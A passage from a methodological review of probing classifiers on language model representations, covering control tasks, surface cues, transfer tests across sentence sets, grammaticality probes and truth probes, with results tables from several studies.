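Description length is thus better than accuracy for judging whether the encoder represents a property or the probe learned the task itself. However, it does not protect against surface cues. If the word "by" predicts the label, a small probe can learn that from a handful of sentences, and the code will be very short, just as it would be if the encoder represented the property well.

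### Whole sentences do not recur

Control tasks work for single words because words recur. If a control task randomly labels "dog" as an adverb, a probe can memorise that label in training and use it on the test set. Sentences in a probing dataset hardly ever recur, so random labels for the training sentences don't help a probe predict those of the test sentences, and a probe that memorises its whole training set will still score at chance. Selectivity is then accuracy on the real task minus chance, which adds no information beyond the accuracy itself. Hewitt and Liang distinguished their control tasks from labels drawn at random for each example, which have no structure to learn.

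The looser version of the control task is now common. Barez and colleagues describe a control task as giving random labels to inputs, and take high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". But a sentence-level probe that had learned only to detect the word "by" would also have high selectivity. In *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026), a probe on whole texts scored 0.968 with the real labels and 0.499 with shuffled ones, giving a selectivity of 0.469, almost exactly the probe's margin over chance. The study's surface baseline, which scored 0.371, is better evidence that wording did not explain the result, although a score so far below chance suggests that some cue reversed between training and test data.

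*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of control. Shuffling the labels tests whether a score could come from label balance or the fitting procedure, while training a classifier on short runs of characters tests how well the text alone predicts the label. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) shows why the second check is needed. A classifier using TF-IDF weights identified with 73% accuracy which of six levels of thinking a question called for, against 16.7% for guessing, and a shuffled-label control would not have detected this.

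A closer equivalent of Hewitt and Liang's method gives random labels to whatever does recur. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run would succeed. States from earlier in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could predict success better than chance from position alone. One control gave all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which kept the link between position and success but removed any other link between the states and their labels. All 50 probes at the layers reported beat this second control. Researchers could apply the same controls to template sentences, with the verb or the sentence frame in place of position.

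Miaschi, Alzetta and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Tasks Under Pressure*, used this kind of shuffle on whole sentences. They took 21,991 Italian sentences of 10 to 30 tokens and trained a linear probe on BERT's sentence vectors to predict 77 grammatical measurements, such as the depth of the parse tree. They then made altered datasets by either shuffling the real values among the sentences or replacing them with random values between the lowest and highest observed. In further versions, they made each kind of change within groups of sentences of the same or similar length.

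With the real values, the predicted and true rankings had an average correlation of 0.66. Shuffling the values across all sentences removed nearly all of that correlation. The researchers take this as a sign that the probe relies on linguistic knowledge, but a probe that relied entirely on a surface cue would also fail, because shuffling breaks the link between the cue and the values.

The versions matched for length are more informative, because the probe can still use length to predict them. With these versions, the score dropped by about 80%, apparently relative to the original. If so, about a fifth of the score could come from length alone, and the share was largest for measurements of tree structure. This is good evidence that length doesn't explain most of BERT's results on this dataset, but the study did not test other cues, such as particular words.

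### Removing what a probe could memorise

In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) make the best-developed case for blaming the data. In edge probing, the probe receives vectors for one or two stretches of text and predicts a label, such as whether "Barack Obama" is a person or whether "he" refers to him. Critics had noted that untrained encoders often score nearly as well as trained ones on these tests, as they do on parts of SentEval, and inferred that the probe itself was learning the task.

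Ray Choudhury and Kalra examined 17 datasets and found that many test items also occurred in the training data. They defined three rules for labeling items without an encoder. One gives an item its training label if it had only one, another guesses from the frequencies of its training labels, and the third guesses evenly among labels. For each rule, they removed the test items it could solve and scored the already trained probes on the rest.

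The table shows the first rule's results for a probe with one hidden layer, on BERT and on a copy of BERT with random weights. The study reports the accuracies on the remaining items and the percentage drops, which together give the accuracies on the full test sets. The gaps are rounded separately.

| Task | Items removed | Trained / random, all items | Gap | Trained / random, remaining items | Gap |
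|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (Penn Treebank) | 97.1% | 97.1 / 82.9 | 14.2 | 84.3 / 48.8 | 35.5 |
| Named entities (CoNLL-2003) | 86.9% | 96.9 / 85.0 | 11.9 | 86.6 / 57.3 | 29.3 |
| Type of grammatical relation (Penn Treebank) | 62.2% | 93.1 / 65.2 | 28.0 | 86.9 / 44.1 | 42.7 |
| Whether two words are related (Penn Treebank) | 68.0% | 90.1 / 82.2 | 7.8 | 86.7 / 80.1 | 6.7 |
| Relation between two nouns (SemEval) | 3.4% | 65.5 / 26.1 | 39.5 | 65.0 / 26.0 | 39.0 |

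In 11 of the 17 datasets, the random encoders lost more than the trained ones, and in eight of those they lost more than twice as much. The probes were the same before and after, so the small gaps in the original tests came largely from the choice of test items. But on the test of whether two words are related, removing more than two thirds of the items did not widen the gap. Something other than memorised pairs, perhaps the distance between the words, must help the random encoder on that test.

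However, the reported shares don't fit the definitions. An item with only one training label is also easy to guess from label frequencies, so the second rule should solve at least as many items as the first. On the Penn Treebank, the second rule reportedly solves 42.0% of items and the first 97.1%. Many English words, such as "love", have more than one part of speech, so it is unlikely that 97.1% of test words had only one in training. On the same test set, Voita and Titov's probe scored 96.3% on random word labels, which is possible only if about 96% of the test words occur in the training data. The filter therefore probably removed every word seen in training, whatever its labels.

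If so, the remaining items test what an encoder's vectors carry about words absent from the probe's training data. Many of these words appeared in BERT's own training data, whereas the random copy had no pretraining and its word vectors are random too. The wider gap is then solid evidence that BERT's vectors carry grammatical information the probe did not have to learn itself. But Pimentel and colleagues' results with fastText suggest that much of this information may come from the word alone rather than the sentence.

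Ray Choudhury and Kalra also argue that measuring description length is unnecessary with datasets this large, because the length of a simple probe's description then depends on its number of weights and not on which encoder supplied the vectors. That reasoning suits linear probes better than the larger ones Voita and Titov used, and Ray Choudhury and Kalra say they don't mean it as a general criticism.

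Researchers can also get clean test items by writing new ones. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tests plain probes on 220 requests whose wording points to the wrong answer about some aspect of what the request requires. Probes on Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) were right about that aspect 79.09% of the time, compared with about 62% for baselines that count words or word sequences. Limiting the probe's complexity would not have produced this result, because a simple probe can follow misleading words as readily as a complex one. Cleaner sentences remove cues, but they don't show whether the encoder already represented the answer or the probe learned to compute it from its training labels. Distinguishing the two still requires a comparison with an untrained encoder or a measure of description length.

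### Changing the classifier and the training size

On the same sentences, the choice of classifier should at least not change which encoder scores best. *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages* (2020) tested this on nine English tasks, most of them from SentEval. It compared seven sentence encoders using four classifiers (logistic regression, a network with a hidden layer, a random forest and Naive Bayes) and six training sizes from 2,000 to 100,000 sentences, then correlated the encoders' scores between settings.

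Logistic regression and the network agreed best, with an average correlation of 0.79. Naive Bayes agreed poorly with both, at about 0.2, and in the worst cases the correlation was negative. Results were least stable with 2,000 training sentences and with 100,000, the size SentEval uses, and most stable with 10,000 and 20,000. The most stable combination was logistic regression with 10,000 sentences.

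The researchers warn against mistaking their "region of stability" for a "region of truth", since a stable setting is not necessarily a correct one. Their measure also favours middling training sizes. If rankings shift gradually as data are added, the smallest and largest sizes will differ most from the average of the others, even if 100,000 sentences give the best answer. And with only seven encoders, moving one of them in the ranking can change a correlation a good deal. The study does establish that a ranking from one classifier and one training size depends on those choices as well as on the encoders.

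The researchers then used logistic regression and about 10,000 sentences to probe encoders in Turkish, Russian and Georgian. For most tasks, the encoders' scores in English had no reliable correlation with their scores in the other languages. Only detecting swapped neighbouring words gave positive correlations for all three languages. The Turkish, Russian and Georgian results agreed more with one another than with the English results.

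The languages differ in grammar, but their datasets also differed in source and class balance. The English tasks drew largely on SentEval's book sentences, the Turkish and Russian tasks partly on annotated treebanks, and the Georgian tasks on a national corpus. In the Turkish task on subject number, one class was five times as common as the other, while the English classes were equal in size. Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska had earlier compared English and Polish using sentences that were translations of each other, and the results for the two languages mostly agreed. So the sentences may explain part of the failure to transfer.

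### Encoded without being needed

Even when the sentences are clean and the probe is suitably restrained, the model may not use a property that the probe can decode. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training encoders on a task in which the property could not help.

The task was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For tense, they kept only training pairs with both sentences in the past tense. Since tense never varied, an encoder could not use it to tell the three answers apart. For comparison, they trained the same encoder on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. They then probed both versions with SentEval's tense task, and repeated the procedure for subject and object number.

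Probes for tense on an LSTM that averages its vectors scored 82.8% when the LSTM was trained only on past-tense sentences and 82.9% after ordinary training. The corresponding scores for subject number were 78.8% and 79.5%. The encoders kept the information even though the task did not require it.

Much of it came from the pre-trained word vectors that the encoders started with. With random starting vectors and ordinary training data, the tense score fell to about 61%. The probes still scored above chance, and again it made little difference whether the property had varied in training.

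Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task from strings of the letters a, b and c. The encoder had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a c at random into half of the strings. A probe detected whether a string contained a c with accuracy well above chance, even though this was irrelevant to the task. Accuracy was lower for encoders with smaller vectors, so an encoder with larger vectors may retain much of its input whether or not the task requires it.

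Researchers have since found the same gap between what probes can decode and what models use by intervening in models. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes could decode how deeply a bracket was nested, even in unfamiliar strings, but deleting the directions they used had almost no effect on the model's behaviour. Sentences built from templates gave the same result. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could decode a concept's category in all four models tested, but in Qwen3 14B the directions involved only weakly affected the words the model predicted.

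A deletion that changes nothing is not conclusive either, because the model may hold the same information in other directions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes this point in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". A successful swap, like those Arora and colleagues made with matched template sentences, is stronger evidence.

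## Do findings hold on sentences built another way?

In a transfer test, researchers train a probe on one set of sentences and score it, without retraining, on a set made by another method. A cue that a program built into the first set should be missing from the second. Suppose a probe has learned from BLiMP's labels that "entreat" marks an unacceptable sentence. In newspaper text, the word is rare and usually used correctly. If the probe still separates acceptable newspaper sentences from unacceptable ones, it must have learned something besides that word.

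A probe that passes a transfer test may still rely on a cue that both sets share. Most errors make a sentence less probable, for example, so a probe that only detects improbable wording could pass many of these tests. A probe that fails may have relied on a cue specific to the first set, but the second set may also be harder or contain words that the encoder represents badly. Knowing how people and simple baselines score on both sets helps in interpreting either result.

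### Nonsense in grammatical sentences

In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a language model could prefer "bark" to "barks" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't, without working out which noun is the subject. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) removed such clues from meaning in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. They collected sentences from parsed corpora in which at least three words separate the two words that must agree in number. A program then made nine nonsense versions of each sentence by replacing every content word with a random real word of the same part of speech and grammatical form. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds".

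The researchers checked, without using a probe, whether a model gave the right form, here "finds", a higher probability than the wrong one. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Language | Original sentences | 5-gram model, original / nonsense | LSTM, original / nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 119 | 63.9 / 52.8 | 92.1 / 85.5 |
| English | 41 | 63.4 / 43.4 | 81.0 / 74.1 |
| Hebrew | 373 | 72.1 / 61.7 | 94.7 / 80.8 |
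| Russian | 442 | 73.5 / 56.8 | 96.1 / 88.8 |

On nonsense sentences, the 5-gram model did about as well as a rule that always picks the more common of the two forms. The LSTM's accuracy fell by between 6.6 and 13.9 points but remained far higher than the 5-gram model's. Italian speakers' accuracy on the same test fell from 94.5% to 88.4%, almost as large a drop as the LSTM's in Italian. The LSTM's drop in Italian is therefore not evidence that it relied on meaning more than people do.

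The English average is less trustworthy because it combines 41 sentences of two types, and accuracy on the two types changed in opposite directions. With the replacement words, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 68.7% on sentences where a clause separated subject and verb, but rose from 67.5% to 82.5% on sentences with pairs of joined verbs. Some of the original joined-verb sentences were ambiguous ("if you have any questions or need"), and the replacement words made them less ambiguous.

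Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, applied the idea to trained probes. They trained the probes on ordinary sentences to recover the links between words in a parse tree, then tested them on other ordinary sentences and on copies with many content words replaced by pseudowords, which look like English words but mean nothing, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". Each copy had the same parse tree as its original, so a probe that relied only on grammar should have scored the same on both.

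Scores fell for BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. With one type of probe, the share of correct links dropped by 15.4 points on average, though BERT stayed 20.4 points above a baseline made of fixed word vectors and positions. The other type predicts how many steps apart two words are in the tree and is scored by rank correlation. Its baseline ignores the words and gives every sentence of the same length the same typical tree. BERT's lead over that baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037 and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 of a rule that links each word to its neighbour.

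Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes used meaning to predict grammar. They do not claim that the models lack grammatical information, because a probe trained on nonsense might have found it, and they had too few pseudowords to train one. The encoders may also have contributed to the probes' errors. They were not trained on these pseudowords, so the vectors they produced may be poor in ways that have little to do with grammar. Gulordava and colleagues avoided this problem by using random real words.

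### Template sets, rewritten and enlarged

Templates allow a more selective test, in which only one feature differs between the training and test data. Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) did this for natural language inference in *Diversify Your Datasets*. They trained BERT itself instead of a probe, but the same reasoning applies to probes. They took 30 sentences containing numbers from an existing dataset, turned several phrases in each into slots, and had crowd workers write six fillers per slot. Every combination of fillers made a new sentence, which a program paired with others that differed only in the number expression. For instance, "more than 4 thousand members" implies "more than 3 thousand" and contradicts "3 thousand".

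BERT at first scored 39.8% on a number-comparison task with three possible answers. After Rozen and colleagues trained it on 10,000 or more examples, it seemed to have learned to compare numbers, even in templates it had not seen in training. But they then trained it only on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on numbers from 60 to 79 or from 200 to 299. Accuracy stayed below 70% even after 20,000 training examples, although the templates were the same as in training. The model did much better on new sentences with numbers from the training range. The researchers suspect that it had mostly memorised pairs of numbers.

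New templates alone had not exposed this. What matters to vary differs from one property to another. For pairs such as "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him", which the researchers built from 28 templates, new verbs made little difference, but sentence structure mattered. A model trained on simple sentences handled complex ones worse than a model trained on complex sentences did.

*Larger Probes Tell a Different Story* (Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky, 2023) enlarged two small datasets from psychology experiments. One had 18 negation pairs, such as "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is not a tree", and the other had 44 pairs that reverse who did what to whom. A model has to predict the last word, and is counted correct if the expected word is among its top five guesses. The researchers made 770 new negation pairs from the original template. They then used GPT-3 to write another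 750 negation pairs and 750 role-reversal pairs, and removed the faulty sentences by hand.

On the affirmative sentences, the smaller BERT's accuracy fell from 100% to 58.4% on the template version and 55.3% on the GPT-3 version. Most of the 22 models lost accuracy, and the rankings changed. RoBERTa-large led on the old role-reversal pairs with 55.7%, but the largest ALBERT model led on the new ones with 29.0%. The finding on negation was partly reversed. The smaller BERT had looked nearly insensitive to negation because adding "not" changed its first guess in only 16.7% of the original pairs (three out of 18), but in the new sets the figure was 53.5% and 35.9%.

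The lower accuracies don't prove that the small sets overstated the models' ability. People's single answers matched the expected word in 58.5% of the new template sentences, 45.5% of GPT-3's negation sentences and 10% of the role-reversal ones, which means many of the new sentences have no obvious answer. Two GPT-2 models also scored higher on some new sentences, rising from 0% on both original sets to 48.3% and 63.6% on the affirmative template sentences. The original scores came from an earlier study, and the rise seems more likely to come from a difference in scoring than from the sentences.

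A larger dataset also doesn't always make it easier to tell models apart. The template version had only a 4% chance of detecting a difference between its two best models, while the version GPT-3 wrote was almost certain to detect one. This may be because the template sentences had only 23 different answers, compared with 63 in GPT-3's sentences, but the two best models also scored almost the same on the template sentences, with 65.9% for GPT-3 and 65.1% for the larger BERT.

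### From damaged sentences to linguists' tests

Two studies from 2026 apply the transfer test to grammaticality. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) built its training data from 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books. A program damaged each sentence by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five neighbouring tokens. For example, deletion turned "They allowed this country to be credible" into "They allowed to be credible". The originals were labelled grammatical and the damaged versions ungrammatical.

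Some of these labels are wrong, because an original can contain an error and a damaged sentence can still be good English. As a check, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 judge 5,000 sentences of each kind. It accepted 93.72% of the originals and 6.28% of the damaged versions. These figures add up to exactly 100%, which would be unlikely if the model had judged each sentence separately. If it instead picked the better sentence of each pair, the check shows that damage usually made a sentence worse, but it is weaker evidence that the damaged sentences were ungrammatical.

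The probe was a logistic regression on the vector of the last token, usually the closing punctuation mark. Wang and colleagues chose the layer by its score on held-out damaged sentences, without using the benchmarks. They then tested probes for six models on BLiMP, on SyntaxGym, and on CoLA, a set of about 10,700 single sentences labelled acceptable or unacceptable. For comparison, they scored each sentence by the model's average log-probability per token.

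The table gives results for the smallest model and the one that scores best on BLiMP. "Within pairs" is the share of pairs in which the acceptable sentence scores higher. The other figures are AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen acceptable sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen unacceptable one. Guessing gives 0.5 on both measures. The English figures are the midpoints of the reported 95% intervals.

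| Test | Llama 3.2 1B, log-probability | Llama 3.2 1B, probe | Gemma 2 9B, log-probability | Gemma 2 9B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, within pairs | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| BLiMP | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| CoLA | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| SyntaxGym | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Swedish | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Dutch, within pairs | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Dutch | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
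| Italian | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Russian | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Japanese | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Chinese, within pairs | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Chinese | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

The probe never saw BLiMP's labels, so it can't have learned the artefacts that let word weights solve many of BLiMP's sets. Artefacts of the damage shouldn't help it either. The program drew inserted words from a list with each word equally likely, so rare words such as "Krenz" are overrepresented in the damaged sentences. But this doesn't help on BLiMP, where the two sentences of a pair share nearly all their words. Length is not a consistent cue even in training, because insertion makes sentences longer and deletion makes them shorter.

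The benefit varied with the grammar being tested. With Gemma 2 9B, the probe raised accuracy within pairs from 71% to 91% for words like "ever" and from 65% to 85% for argument structure. On ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the reader can supply, the probe scored 74%, compared with 82% for log-probability.

Transfer in the other direction was nearly perfect. Probes trained on BLiMP's labels reached an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98 on the damaged corpus sentences, where BLiMP's word lists don't help. A probe trained on all of BLiMP must therefore learn more than the artefacts that Bhattacharya and colleagues found in its individual sets. It is hard to say how much more, because random insertions and deletions are easy to detect.

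Improbable wording is the most obvious cue that damaged sentences and linguists' examples could share. Wang and colleagues offer evidence against the probe relying on it. The rank correlation between the probe's scores and log-probability was only 0.23 to 0.31 on BLiMP and at most 0.47 on CoLA. The probe was also worse than log-probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". A probe that simply measured a sentence's probability should have done about as well.

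Adding log-probability to the probe's input brought no consistent gain, but this is weaker evidence because the vectors already contain much of that information. A second probe explained between 51% and 68% of the variance in log-probability from the last token's vector.

A narrower version of the explanation, that the probe responds to the most surprising word in a sentence, is harder to rule out. An ungrammatical sentence often has one very surprising word, and averaging over all the words dilutes the surprise, so such a probe would correlate only moderately with the average. The plausibility result is some evidence against this version too, since "battle" is also a surprising word, but the study did not directly measure how surprising each sentence's most surprising word was.

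English vocabulary can't explain the results in other languages. Gains in those languages are large for Gemma 2 9B, except on the Dutch pairs, but mostly slight for the small Llama model. In the same Llama model, probes trained on one non-English benchmark did poorly on the others, with AUCs between 0.49 and 0.60. The researchers suggest that English dominates the models' internal representations. But these probes were trained on each benchmark's own labels, not on damaged corpus text, so both the language and the method of construction changed.

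### One direction for many kinds of error

Li and Kim used an even simpler probe, which takes the difference between two averages. Let μ₁ be the average vector of the grammatical training sentences and μ₀ the average of the ungrammatical ones. For a new sentence with vector x, the probe computes

θ = μ₁ − μ₀

P(grammatical) = σ(θ · x)

where σ is the function that logistic regression uses to turn a score into a probability. The prediction is "grammatical" when θ · x is above zero. If the averages were (0.4, −0.1) and (−0.4, 0.1), θ would be (0.8, −0.2). A sentence with the vector (0.3, 0.5) would then score 0.24 − 0.10 = 0.14 and count as grammatical. Since nothing adjusts θ to fit individual sentences, the probe has little room to memorise. But anything that differs on average between the two classes still ends up in θ, including surface cues.

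Li and Kim reduced that risk by fitting the probe to LI-Adger, whose examples come from linguistics articles and a syntax textbook. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* describes the set as 2,391 minimal pairs with both graded human ratings and choices between sentences. Because the set has hundreds of sentence types, a quirk of any one type hardly affects the averages. Li and Kim then tested the probe on BLiMP with 25 models ranging from 14 million to 14 billion parameters.

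The researchers trained each probe on 1,600 sentences and repeated every test with 100 random samples. They counted a BLiMP set as a success if accuracy was significantly higher than that of probes with shuffled labels, and by at least five points. The smallest model had 9 successes out of 67 sets, Qwen3-14B had 63, and every other model had at least 27.

A probe can count as successful with only 55% accuracy. In the five models with the strongest results, successful English probes averaged 66.6%. When Li and Kim compared sentences within pairs, the probe did up to 13.4 points worse than string probability in small models and up to 6.9 points better in some large ones. Wang and colleagues found larger gains, but they trained their probe's weights and chose its layer, while Li and Kim always used the last layer.

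#### Where the signal begins

Annotations in 40 BLiMP sets mark the word at which a sentence becomes ungrammatical, such as "likes" in "These dogs likes to jump". Li and Kim trained a probe on each set and tested it on all 40. They did this with vectors from the token before the error, the error itself and the end of the sentence. Before the error, neither sentence in a pair is ungrammatical, so a probe that succeeds there must be using some other difference.

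The probe did not succeed before the error, where its accuracy stayed between 2.6 points below and 1.7 points above that of the shuffled-label probes. Li and Kim used this range to set their five-point threshold. This control is less demanding than it looks because the models process text from left to right. If two sentences are the same up to the error, their vectors before it are identical and no probe could tell them apart. The control is therefore informative only for pairs that differ earlier, for instance in an opening "no" or "most". Li and Kim also subtracted each token's average vector so that the probe couldn't succeed just by identifying the current word.

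Probes succeeded at the error and more widely at the end of the sentence, mostly even when they had been trained on a different kind of error. Excluding tests within the same grammatical phenomenon lowered the success rate by about four points at the error and two at the end of the sentence. Accuracy depended more on whether the phenomenon matched, and was 14.0 points higher at the error and 6.6 points higher at the end of the sentence when probes were trained and tested on the same one.

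Part of that advantage comes from sentences that look alike. Accuracy was higher when two sets had similar sentence lengths, shared more words or had more similar vectors. After a regression controlled for these three measures, accuracy remained well above that of the shuffled-label probes. These measures therefore don't fully explain the transfer, but the regression can't remove similarities they miss, such as a common sentence frame. All 40 sets come from BLiMP's generator, so transfer from LI-Adger to BLiMP is the stronger test.

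#### Probability and plausibility

To separate grammaticality from probability, Li and Kim trained probes on ungrammatical sentences from the most probable fifth and grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth. A probe that relied on probability alone would have learned to call improbable sentences grammatical, and would have scored below chance on normal test sentences. Yet no model's score fell by more than 3.19 points, and some rose. This is much more direct evidence than a weak correlation, although it too concerns the probability of the whole sentence, not of its most surprising word.

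Plausibility was harder to separate from grammaticality. Grammaticality probes succeeded on 11.2% of tests unrelated to grammar, such as telling possible events from impossible ones or true statements from false ones. Probes trained on those contrasts succeeded on 11.5% of the grammar tests. By comparison, transfer from one grammar set to another succeeded 55.9% of the time. So θ captures some general oddness as well as grammaticality.

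Li and Kim then tried to remove that part. They computed a direction φ from the plausibility and similar datasets in the same way as θ, and subtracted from θ whatever lay along φ:

θ' = θ − (θ · φ / ‖φ‖²) φ

The new probe did almost as well as the old one. Subtracting an average of 26 directions from other grammar probes instead made accuracy fall to chance, so the subtraction does remove a signal when one is present.

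Li and Kim also trained probes on plausible sentences and tested them on nonsensical ones with the same grammatical contrasts. Accuracy fell by only 1.06 points on average, and by 4.34 in the worst-affected model. The test resembles that of Gulordava and colleagues, which used real words in senseless combinations. Li and Kim leave pseudowords, on which the parse-tree probes did poorly, to future work.

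How well probes transferred across languages depended heavily on the model. Li and Kim trained probes on English and tested them on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Chinese. The English-trained probes did only slightly worse than probes trained on the tested language for two Llama models, but much worse for OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B.

Neither 2026 study ran the same transfer test on an untrained model or a classifier trained on word sequences. Such a baseline matters because counts of three-word sequences had already roughly matched BabyBERTa's performance on LI-Adger. The results are unlikely to be artefacts of a single template or editing rule, but they don't show how much of the transfer simple word statistics could achieve.

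### Constructions that no linguist recognises

A high probing score can also mislead when the category being probed is doubtful. Dunn and Eida (2025), in *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, asked what would happen if a linguist proposed a grammatical construction that doesn't exist. They collected 100 corpus sentences for each of five clause types, including passives and sentences with two objects, and checked that each group contained only one construction.

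Dunn and Eida first tested GPT-4 with invented names such as "the Pristine Exemplar construction". Each prompt gave a name, an example and six sentences of the same type, and asked for the three that belonged to the construction. They report that GPT-4 was 90% to 95% consistent in which sentences it grouped together or kept apart, whatever the name or example.

That figure may be inflated. A hundred sentences form 4,950 possible pairs, but the 100 prompts behind each result contain only 1,500 pairs, so most pairs that appeared did so only once. A pair that appears once will always look consistent, and the study does not mention excluding such pairs.

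In their second experiment, Dunn and Eida averaged the token vectors that Pythia, a model with 1.4 billion parameters, produced for each sentence. They then trained a logistic regression probe to tell the five real clause types apart. The probe's F-scores ranged from 0.88 to 0.93. The scores fell to between 0.79 and 0.87 when the researchers subtracted the vector of a shuffled copy of each sentence to remove the influence of its words.

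The researchers then split each clause type into two fake constructions with k-means, a method that finds two centres and assigns every vector to the nearer one. Probes distinguished the fake constructions with F-scores of 0.93 to 0.99, higher than for the real ones. In one case k-means produced only one group, so there was nothing to probe. The fake constructions had no visible grammatical basis. For example, "You can change the color of a control" fell into one and "You change the layout by moving the fields to predefined drop areas" into the other.

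Dunn and Eida's experiment gives only weak support to their conclusions that the model has learned constructions that people don't have and that probing would confirm almost any hypothesis. They made the classes by running k-means on the same vectors that they then gave the probe. K-means always divides vectors along a straight boundary, which is the kind of boundary a linear probe fits, so high scores were close to guaranteed. The labels for a linguist's false hypothesis would be chosen without seeing the vectors, and Dunn and Eida did not test how a probe would score on such labels.

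The result shows that a probe can separate two classes cleanly when the distinction means nothing to a linguist. Researchers could not have run a transfer test on the fake constructions, because nobody can write new examples of a class defined only by one model's vectors. People can judge whether a new sentence is grammatical without looking inside a model, so Wang and colleagues and Li and Kim could change the sentences while keeping the question the same.

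## The same design used to detect truth and test-taking

Researchers also train probes to distinguish true statements from false ones, and evaluation questions from ordinary requests. They build these datasets with templates, sampling and rewriting, as they do for grammar, and the sentences can contain the same kinds of surface cues.

### True and false statements from templates

Marks and Tegmark (2023) asked in *The Geometry of Truth* whether language models represent truth the same way across topics and sentence types. Their templates include "The city of [city] is in [country]", "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'" and "x is larger than y", where x and y are number words between fifty-one and ninety-nine. Each set uses one template and one topic, so any variety in topic or sentence type comes from having several sets.

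For the city set, Marks and Tegmark drew false countries in proportion to their frequency in the true statements. If 20 of every 100 true statements end in "China", roughly 20 of every 100 false ones do too. Many large cities are in China, so if the program had chosen false countries evenly, most statements ending in "China" would have been true, and the country name would have been a cue to the answer.

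They also joined pairs of city statements with "and". Each statement is true with probability 1/√2, about 0.71, so both are true half the time. That balances the labels, but a probe that detected only whether the first statement was true would still score 79%.

A harder problem is that language models tend to assign higher probability to true statements. The correlation between truth and the log-probability from Llama-2-70B was 0.85 in the city set and 0.95 in the Spanish set. Marks and Tegmark therefore made negated versions with "not", which reversed the labels and changed the correlations to −0.63 for the city set and −0.89 for the Spanish set. For example, the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false.

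As a further control, they collected 10,000 model-written texts, each ending in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely. Probes trained to tell these endings apart did well on the Spanish statements but worse than chance on some sets where truth and probability conflict. Probable wording therefore can't explain all of the truth probes' success.

Marks and Tegmark did not report results for a text-only classifier. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) later trained one on short runs of words and characters. It scored between 45% and 65% on nine of the eleven true/false sets, but 99% on "larger than" and 97% on "smaller than". The number sets contain 1,980 statements each, and in 1,620 of them the two numbers have different tens digits. Counts of "ninety" and "than ninety" show whether the word is in the first or second number, so a classifier can add points for a large first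 number and subtract them for a large second one.

That rule does not help with Spanish vocabulary. Garg trained the text classifier on both number sets, and it scored 49% on the Spanish statements, whereas Marks and Tegmark's probes scored 97% with both Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B. This is good evidence that the probes had found something more general than wording.

When trained only on "larger than" statements, the text classifier scored 0% on "smaller than" statements, because every cue it had learned now predicted the wrong label. The probe on the 13B model scored 7%, almost as if it had learned the same rule, and the probe on the 70B model scored 55%. Marks and Tegmark found that training on statements together with their opposites improved accuracy on other sets. In the combined data, a large first number goes with "true" in one half and "false" in the other, so the cue cancels out,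 much as cues do in BLiMP's mirror-image sets.

### What "not" does to a truth probe

The negated sets followed a warning from Levinstein and Herrmann (2023). In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, they rebuilt the truth probes of Azaria and Mitchell using vectors from LLaMA 30B. They trained each probe on six topics, such as animals and inventions, and tested it on a seventh. Then they negated some of the test statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and reversed their labels. The table gives the range of accuracy over three layers, in per cent.

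| Topic | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81.0–82.6 | 37.3–40.8 | 52.6–60.1 |
| Companies | 72.2–76.6 | 43.1–55.5 | 56.7–62.9 |

Extra training that included the original statements from the tested topic and negated statements from the other topic helped only a little. A probe that ignored "not" would have scored about 18% on the negated facts, since it would have been wrong wherever it had been right on the original statements. The actual scores suggest that negation changed the vectors in a way that kept the same rule from identifying truth. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned some other feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences. They expected more negated examples to produce better probes, but doubted that this would solve the general problem.

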